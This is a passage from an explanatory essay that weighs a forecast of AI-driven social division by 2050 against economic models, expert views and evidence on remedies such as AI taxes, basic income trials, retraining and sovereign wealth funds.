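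The extreme scenario comes closest to Hunter-Torricke's forecast. Labour's share falls by a quarter while the economy grows by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would without AI, and owners receive all the gain. Cognitive jobs, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American workers, so most workers are in the group whose pay falls.

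But builders, cleaners and electricians get large pay rises, which Hunter-Torricke does not predict. This is partly because Korinek and colleagues left out advances in robotics, which is also the main reason they stopped at 2030. Capable robots would probably erase much of that gain. The result also depends on how quickly investors can supply more machines and computing power. If supply responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, average pay in the extreme scenario would end up 9% below its no-AI level instead of 10% above it.

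The model does not show who owns the capital and leaves out politics, but some of its results are easy to check. Korinek and colleagues expect the three scenarios to diverge mostly after 2027, so the small effects seen so far fit all three. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the American labour share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed had expected 54.3% in 2030. If both figures use the same official series, the share is already below their 2030 forecast, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

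### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tawil (2026) sorts opinions about AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within roughly a decade. The "patient" expect it to replace and assist workers gradually over several decades, and the "excited" expect it to create more work than it removes. Hunter-Torricke is in the alarmed camp, but people can share its view of jobs without accepting his forecast of a divided society.

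Both the alarmed and the excited have precedents. A supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one supervisor needs fewer people, because customers don't buy more groceries as a result. But Tawil cites a study in which Finnish manufacturers that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. Some of the excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to create new work. Others, such as the economist David Autor, think new work depends on how societies choose to develop and use AI.

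Those who expect slow change doubt that AI will soon be capable and reliable enough to replace people, and they expect companies to take years to reorganise around it. Later results have undermined their argument about capability more than their argument about adoption. Tawil supports the capability argument with the best score on the Remote Labor Index in March 2026, 4.17%, but by November the best score was about ten times as high.

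The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known members of this camp. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe software development as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and check the product and take responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the middle layer, writing the code. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold, but releases rose by only 30%.

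If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI makes it instant, the other 60% of her work still takes as long as before, so she can finish at most 67% more work. To raise her output much further, AI would have to help with the decisions and the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep those tasks, partly because laws and professional standards can require a person to be accountable even when AI could do the work.

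Whether her job is safe then depends on demand. If engineers become 67% more productive and customers want only 30% more software, companies will need about a fifth fewer engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is far from its limit, and they may well be right, but demand for tax returns seems less likely to grow much.

In slides on the *AI as Normal Technology* thesis, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Because 2050 is more than two decades away, his view conflicts more with Hunter-Torricke's ten-year deadline than with the 2050 date.

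Daron Acemoglu, whose work on tasks and automation underlies much of this debate, made one of the lowest estimates of productivity gains from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks over ten years, with an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% for the whole decade. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu's estimate had changed little, to about 0.55%, and that he thought very large gains would require something close to AGI.

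Acemoglu said in August that AI was making genuine advances in coding, science and mathematics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). But his estimate covers only ten years and depends on AI being useful for few tasks, so it is a poor guide to 2050 if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

Acemoglu also doubts that a society with mass unemployment would be stable. He said in June that history suggests there would be revolutions if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work. Revolutions would make it harder for an elite to keep its position until 2050, though they often replace one elite with another.

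### Warnings and promises from AI companies

Some of the people building AI expect job losses as large as those Hunter-Torricke forecasts. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment reaches 11.9% in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's study, which is within that range. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only 6% unemployment in 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly.

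Amodei has also warned about concentrated wealth, in more measurable terms than Hunter-Torricke. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk's fortune had already exceeded that. Amodei thinks AI could create personal fortunes of several trillion dollars.

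Other technology leaders emphasise abundance. Demis Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI's impact could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution's and perhaps ten times as fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. Musk predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and money would eventually stop mattering.

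Hunter-Torricke used to work for both Hassabis and Musk. He shares their belief that AI will be able to do most work but disagrees with them about who will benefit. Hassabis has rightly called fair distribution more of a political question, so his forecast of abundance doesn't rule out the divided society that Hunter-Torricke fears.

The abundance Musk predicts and the extreme division Hunter-Torricke predicts could arrive together. If an economy grew by 15% a year for 20 years, roughly the rate that Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches in 2030, it would end up about 16 times as large. If the poorer half's share of income fell from 15% to 1% over the same period, its total income would still rise by about 9%, while the richer half's would grow to about 19 times its original level.

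### Capability, adoption and politics

Karger and colleagues tried to measure whether economists disagree more about how likely different AI scenarios are or about the effects each would have. For labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given scenario accounted for about 40% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood for only 0.2%. Most of the rest came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about AI.

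The result probably understates the importance of capability. The scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for 2030. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. For participation in 2030, where this problem hardly arises, disagreement about the effects of a given scenario accounted for only 12% of the variation.

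Hunter-Torricke disagrees with Acemoglu mainly about how capable AI will become, because Acemoglu accepts that something close to AGI would have much larger effects. Better evidence about AI could settle much of that disagreement within a few years. Hunter-Torricke's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is more about adoption, especially whether companies and governments will keep people in charge of decisions.

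How fast AI is adopted matters less for a forecast about 2050 than for one about 2036, but it could still matter. Tawil notes that factories took more than 40 years to reorganise around electricity. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would last until the 2060s.

Hunter-Torricke disagrees with Hassabis, Altman and Musk almost entirely about politics, specifically who will own the machines and whether governments will tax the owners. The published numbers are least useful on these questions, because Korinek and colleagues leave politics out, and Karger and colleagues asked economists about specific policies but not about whether most people would keep enough power to demand them.

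### How to test the forecast

Hunter-Torricke calls the bad future "the most likely one", which could still mean a chance below 50%. If he gave a divided world a 40% chance and two better ones 30% each, division would be the most likely outcome but would probably not happen. His forecast also requires AI to replace most workers, wealth to concentrate, poorer countries to fall behind and the division to last. Suppose the first step has a 70% chance, and each later step has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 24%.

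He would also need to say how large the elite is. One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, while one person in 10,000 is about 800,000. The richest 1% is a reasonable choice because economists and health researchers already measure it in many countries.

The tests below use data that researchers already collect, at least for some countries. The thresholds are debatable, but they are demanding because Hunter-Torricke predicts something that "goes beyond inequality".

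| Part of the forecast | Measure | Result in 2050 that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost economic prospects | Worldwide median income, after taxes, benefits and inflation | Lower than in 2026, although world output per person has grown by at least half |
| Extreme concentration of wealth | Share owned by the richest 10% of American households | Above 90%, compared with 71% in 2023 |
| Longer lives for the elite only | Life expectancy by income in large countries | At least ten years higher for the richest 1%, but no higher for the poorer half |
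| Lost political power | Share of the world's people living in democracies, as V-Dem counts them | Below 10%, compared with 26% in 2025 |
| A permanent division | Chance that a child from the poorer half of families reaches the richest tenth | Below 1%, when equal opportunity would give 10% |

The wealth threshold is above 80% because the United States reached that level in the 1930s without splitting into anything like two species. High mobility in 2050 would be strong evidence against a permanent division, though low mobility could not prove one. The income test matters most. If the typical person is richer in 2050, has better healthcare and can still vote out a government, Hunter-Torricke will have been wrong about the majority, even if a few people own trillions.

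He would also need to define "this trajectory", or he could explain away any failure by saying that the world had changed course. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, transfers worth about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI. Hunter-Torricke could say, for example, that the trajectory has changed if the largest economies introduce new payments to households worth at least 5% of GDP, funded by taxes on capital. If they don't, and the five tests fail, his forecast was wrong.

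Hunter-Torricke's forecast can be checked in part before 2050. He could enter his expectations about jobs into Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model that calculates what a reader's assumptions imply for 2030. A forecast for 2036, when he thinks the time to change course runs out, would be even more useful. He might predict that by then American GDP will have grown by a quarter while median household income has fallen below its 2023 level of $80,610, after inflation. If both had risen by a quarter instead, he should be less confident about 2050.

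## The remedies he proposes and the evidence on them

Hunter-Torricke thinks governments could still prevent the division he forecasts by sharing the "economic surpluses" from AI. He proposes progressive taxes on "AI-powered corporations", well-funded support for displaced workers and, "in many contexts", universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. He also wants rich countries to share AI technology and surpluses with the rest of the world through a "Global Marshall Plan", named after the American aid that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He gives no tax rates, payment levels or budgets, and concedes that his ideas "are not realistic given where we are now".

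He has been inconsistent about UBI. He endorses it in the essay, but TIME reports that he criticises it as unworkable at scale and offers no alternative. When TIME pressed him on what should replace the present economic system, he said, "I don't know the answer to 99% of these things." On RTÉ, he said "none of those systems at all have been tested", and he objected to a future in which most people live on a subsistence payment while others get "such vast rewards". He also writes in the essay that UBI probably won't work without "vast international cooperation". He may support the aim while doubting every current design, but it is unclear whether he would want a government to introduce it.

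The American policy writer Matt Bruenig argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that welfare states already have ways to support people without jobs. He says most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners or carers, for example, and that more productive technology makes this support "easier to implement, not harder". Bruenig is right that such systems exist, since Britain pays a state pension to about 13 million people. But today's workers pay for much of that, so the harder problem is where the money would come from if they lost their wages.

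### What governments could tax

A government that taxed "AI-powered corporations" would have to define which companies count, because almost every large company may use AI heavily within a few years. It could avoid the problem by taxing high profits at any company. But AI companies can shift their profits to tax havens on paper. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax to discourage this. In January 2026, under American pressure, they exempted US-based groups from its main cross-border rules, although countries can still apply the minimum to profits those groups report locally.

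A government could tax computing power instead of profits, because data centres are harder to hide. A company could then build its next data centre abroad and serve the same customers over the internet.

Taxes on investors have a different weakness, which is that shareholders usually owe capital gains tax only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion can keep them, borrow $100 million against them to live on, and owe nothing on the gain. A consumption tax, such as value-added tax (VAT), would apply to the $100 million if she spent it in her home country, but that is only 1% of her gain.

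Governments now rely mainly on taxing work, which would become a problem if Hunter-Torricke is right about wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most a government could raise from wages as a share of national output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but only 18% when capital receives 80%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. If the capital share passed about 71%, no tax on wages could raise that much. The economy might be much larger by then, so revenue in dollars could still grow, but governments would probably need more money too. Isabel Ortiz and Bill Shoulder, writing for Inter Press Service, call the combination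 of lower revenue and higher need a "fiscal vise".

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as labour's share shrinks. At a rate of 25%, £100 buys £80 of goods, whether the money came from a salary or shares. On its own, such a tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have. Returning the revenue as equal payments changes this. Someone who buys £20,000 of goods pays £5,000 in tax, and someone who buys £200,000 pays £50,000. If the government gives each of them £10,000, the first gains £5,000 and the second loses £40,000.

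Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax replacing every American tax would have to add 37.5% to prices, before paying for anything new. At a rate that high, more people would buy on the black market or do things for themselves.

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the robots and computers that businesses use as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, because such a tax discourages the investment that makes the economy richer. They prefer to tax AI services that people buy for their own use. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale on AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. This tax would miss much of the paid use of AI if the government exempted business customers, as Korinek and Lockwood want. People could also avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

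Hunter-Torricke's proposal works best as a tax on rents, meaning returns above the minimum an investor needs to invest. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return and earns 30%, a government could in theory take most of the other 22 percentage points, and the company would still build it. In practice, officials would struggle to work out how much of the return is rent. Investors may have accepted nine failures in the hope of one such success, and they would back fewer risky projects if a government took all the gains from the successes.

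Korinek and Lockwood also imagine a later stage in which even consumption taxes fail, because the few owners already have everything they want and AI systems reinvest nearly all they earn. Each year the government can take more for people now or leave more capital to grow, a choice they compare to harvesting a growing tree. The best tax is about 4% of AI capital a year in the simplest version of their model, and about 11% with different assumptions about growth and people's preferences.

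Korinek has ties to Anthropic, which these taxes would affect. Korinek and Lockwood's paper discloses his unpaid seat on the company's Economic Advisory Council. By June 2026, when he gave a Bank of England lecture called *Transformative AI*, he was also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute. AI companies would welcome the advice not to tax computing power yet, but it follows from a well-known economic result published in 1971.

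Even if AI makes a country richer, its government may not have a surplus to share. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a case in which AI raises American business productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, GDP is about 16% higher than it would be without the extra growth, but federal revenue as a share of GDP is only 0.14 percentage points higher. Federal debt still grows from 101% of GDP to about 136%, compared with 175% without the extra growth. Most of that improvement comes from letting public spending shrink relative to the economy, which is the opposite of Hunter-Torricke's plan.

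### What a basic income would cost

Britain has about 55 million adults. Paying each of them £1,000 a month, slightly less than the full new state pension, would cost £660 billion a year before any savings. That is more than a fifth of GDP and nearly half of all government spending. Benefits and state pensions cost more than £300 billion a year, so abolishing them all would cover about half the cost. But some disabled people and tenants with high rents now receive more than £1,000 a month, and they would be worse off.

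The gross cost of a UBI exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay the money back in tax. A worker who receives £12,000 and pays £12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. A negative income tax can achieve the same result with less money changing hands. Suppose the government guarantees everyone £12,000 and withdraws 30p for each pound earned. Someone with no earnings gets £12,000, someone earning £20,000 gets £6,000, and someone earning £40,000 gets nothing. A UBI of £12,000 combined with an extra 30% income tax would leave each of them with the same amount as under the negative income tax.

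A paper from Google DeepMind, Hunter-Torricke's former employer, supports this version. *Economic Policy for AGI* used an automated method to assess 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. Such a tax requires officials to know what people earn, so those whose income changes every week may receive the wrong amount.

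Economic growth would make a fixed payment of £12,000 easier to afford. But if other people's incomes doubled, those who lived on the payment would fall far behind, which is the future Hunter-Torricke objected to on RTÉ. Raising the payment as fast as the economy grew would keep its cost above a fifth of GDP.

### What the cash trials found

Researchers have tested regular cash payments, although no country has run a permanent national universal basic income large enough to live on. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials, partly funded by Sam Altman. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Illinois and Texas, and had household incomes averaging about $30,000.

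Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group. Recipients were also two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments, but the extra $12,000 a year still left them much better off. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not, on average, find better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

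The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. Researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years, and in 80 villages for two years. Adults in another 71 villages received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found no fall in the total amount of work, though people moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. The promise of 12 years of payments led to more new businesses than the two-year payments did, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. Many in the 12-year group pooled their money in savings clubs, whose members took turns to receive a large sum.

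These results are good evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but they cannot show how a national scheme would turn out. The money came from outside donors, so nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. The American recipients were too few to affect rents or wages where they lived, and they knew the payments would end after three years. GiveDirectly's trial can detect changes in local prices because it pays whole villages, and the researchers found little inflation. But the effects of $0.75 a day in a farming village are a poor guide to the effects of £1,000 a month in London. Both trials also took place in economies where people could find work. If AI could do most jobs cheaply, the concern would largely shift from people working an hour less to whether they could live on the payment permanently.

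### Retraining and wage insurance

People who lose a long-held job often earn less for many years. A study of workers who lost such jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s found that they still earned about 25% less several years later. Retraining has had mixed success in preventing these losses.

The US government tested its main training programme by randomly assigning people in 28 areas to different levels of help. Those who got one-to-one job counselling earned more, but those who were also offered money for training had not gained anything further in earnings after 30 months. Benjamin Hyman found better results among workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition and applied for retraining and income support. It was largely luck whether a lenient or a strict official handled an application, so he compared the applicants who got lenient officials with those who got strict ones. Those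 who received help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

Courses designed with employers for particular industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials in which such programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. However, these programmes usually screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a government could not expect the same results from training every displaced clerk.

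All these programmes trained people for jobs that employers still needed people to do. If Hunter-Torricke is right that AI will keep improving at whatever people retrain for, a two-year course could be out of date by the time it ends. Retraining makes more sense if AI replaces some occupations and leaves others short of staff, as in the scenario from Anthropic's economists in which builders and electricians get large pay rises.

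Wage insurance helps people take a new job even if it pays less. An American scheme for older workers hurt by trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Hyman and two colleagues found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence promising but warns that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. Governments would therefore need to expand a scheme very quickly while their tax revenue was falling.

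### A Global Marshall Plan

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave about $13 billion to 16 European countries between 1948 and 1952, spending roughly 1.1% of its GDP each year. In 2024, the main donor countries gave $212 billion in aid to poorer countries, or 0.33% of their combined national income, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Giving the same share as the Marshall Plan would raise that to about $700 billion.

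Even that would not pay for much. GiveDirectly's payments are about $270 per person a year. Paying the same to every adult in the poorer countries outside China, roughly 3.4 billion people, would cost about $920 billion a year and leave nothing for power stations, schools or computers. Hunter-Torricke also wants his plan to help pay for climate adaptation, for which he says the Global South needs $1.3 trillion a year, or about 2% of the donor countries' income.

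The original plan also had an easier task, because Western Europe already had engineers, factories and experienced governments and needed to rebuild. Many poor countries would have to build electricity grids and train teachers before AI could do much for them. The economic historians Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen have also argued that the original plan's money mattered less than the market reforms that came with it.

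Getting donors to agree is an even bigger obstacle. The United States funded the Marshall Plan alone in 1948 because it feared Soviet influence and wanted customers for its exports. A global plan would need many donors, each with an incentive to let the others pay. Most AI profits would probably be made in the United States and China, and each would worry about technology reaching the other's allies. Donors have also been reducing aid recently. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027.

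Rivalry could still produce some of the sharing that Hunter-Torricke wants, as it did during the Cold War. Competition between American and Chinese AI companies already spreads the technology without a treaty, but it does not spread the profits. A Filipino call-centre worker who loses her job can use a free Chinese model, but neither China nor the United States has promised her an income.

### Owning a share of the AI companies

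Governments could also own part of the AI companies, an idea Hunter-Torricke does not develop. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, because a public fund holding AI shares would grow if profits rose sharply and tax revenue from wages shrank. If AI disappointed, the fund would earn little, but the government could still tax wages. A government could buy the shares gradually at the market price, which would not discourage investment the way a heavy tax on profits might.

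The payments would be small at first. If the US government owned a tenth of AI companies worth $20 trillion in total and paid out 4% of its holding each year, each American adult would get about $300 a year. To pay every adult $1,000 a month, the fund would need about $80 trillion, more than two and a half times American GDP. Such a fund would be a poor substitute for wages unless AI companies became far more valuable, as Hunter-Torricke expects them to.

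Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. The payments are popular, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's money because the state was short of revenue. A fund that owned AI shares would also give a government a reason to protect AI profits. If the government encouraged competition, AI prices would fall, but so would the dividend.

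Under another proposal, universal basic capital, people would own the shares themselves, so a future government would find it harder to take them back. But people who needed money for rent might sell early, and the shares could end up with the rich unless the law limited sales. Companies could also make a voluntary promise, called a windfall clause, to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. The promise costs them nothing unless they earn such profits, but it may be hard to enforce once they have earned trillions.

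### What the AI companies propose

The largest AI developers have published plans that go further than Hunter-Torricke's in some respects. OpenAI wants governments to rely less on income and payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits, capital gains and automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments would be enough. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share in AI's output.

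Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups its ideas by how severe the disruption is. It suggests training grants and closing tax loopholes in almost any scenario, taxes on computing or tokens if many people lose their jobs, and public funds with stakes in AI companies if change is very fast. Dario Amodei announced a framework on job displacement in June and promised it "substantial financial backing" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). Knight quotes him as saying that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax.

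Google DeepMind has launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. All three of its directors, including Demis Hassabis, are from Google, but the institute says its essays are not Google's official view, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. One essay, *Economic Policy for AGI* by DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), covers much of the same ground as the company's paper on negative income tax. It compares eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and power, their feasibility, and whether they would hold up in different futures. Hunter-Torricke's complaint that "there is no plan" is therefore weaker than it was in February, though the publication of these proposals by companies does not mean that governments have adopted them.

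All three companies have an interest in the outcome. People who expect a basic income may be less hostile to AI that threatens their jobs, and they will still have money to spend on it. Universal basic compute would distribute something OpenAI sells. But several of the proposed taxes would cost the companies a great deal, which makes their support more credible. Hunter-Torricke told TIME that the design of a new economy "shouldn't belong" to the AI labs, and even good proposals from them need independent checking.

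Voters may not choose the most effective policies. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 ideas, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. CSAIP, which both develops such policies and measures their popularity, warns that some of the policies large enough to address the problem face "an uphill battle" for public support.

### What Britain has done

Hunter-Torricke sits on the board of the Treasury, which would have to fund his proposals in Britain. So far, the government has concentrated on skills. In January 2026, it set a target of giving 10 million workers some AI training by 2030 and announced a unit to study AI's effects on work. The same month, the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that people in government were "definitely" talking about a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but it was not official policy. The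 government has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI unit, which can invest in British AI companies. If all of that went into shares, they would be worth about £9 per adult.

British taxes favour software over staff. Since April 2025, employers have paid National Insurance of 15% on each worker's earnings above £5,000, up from 13.8% above £9,100. For someone earning £30,000, that comes to £3,750 a year, and a firm that spends £30,000 on AI software pays no equivalent charge. OpenAI's proposal to tax payrolls less and profits more would reduce this advantage for software.

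Britain has a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised about £800 million in 2024–25, or roughly £15 per adult.
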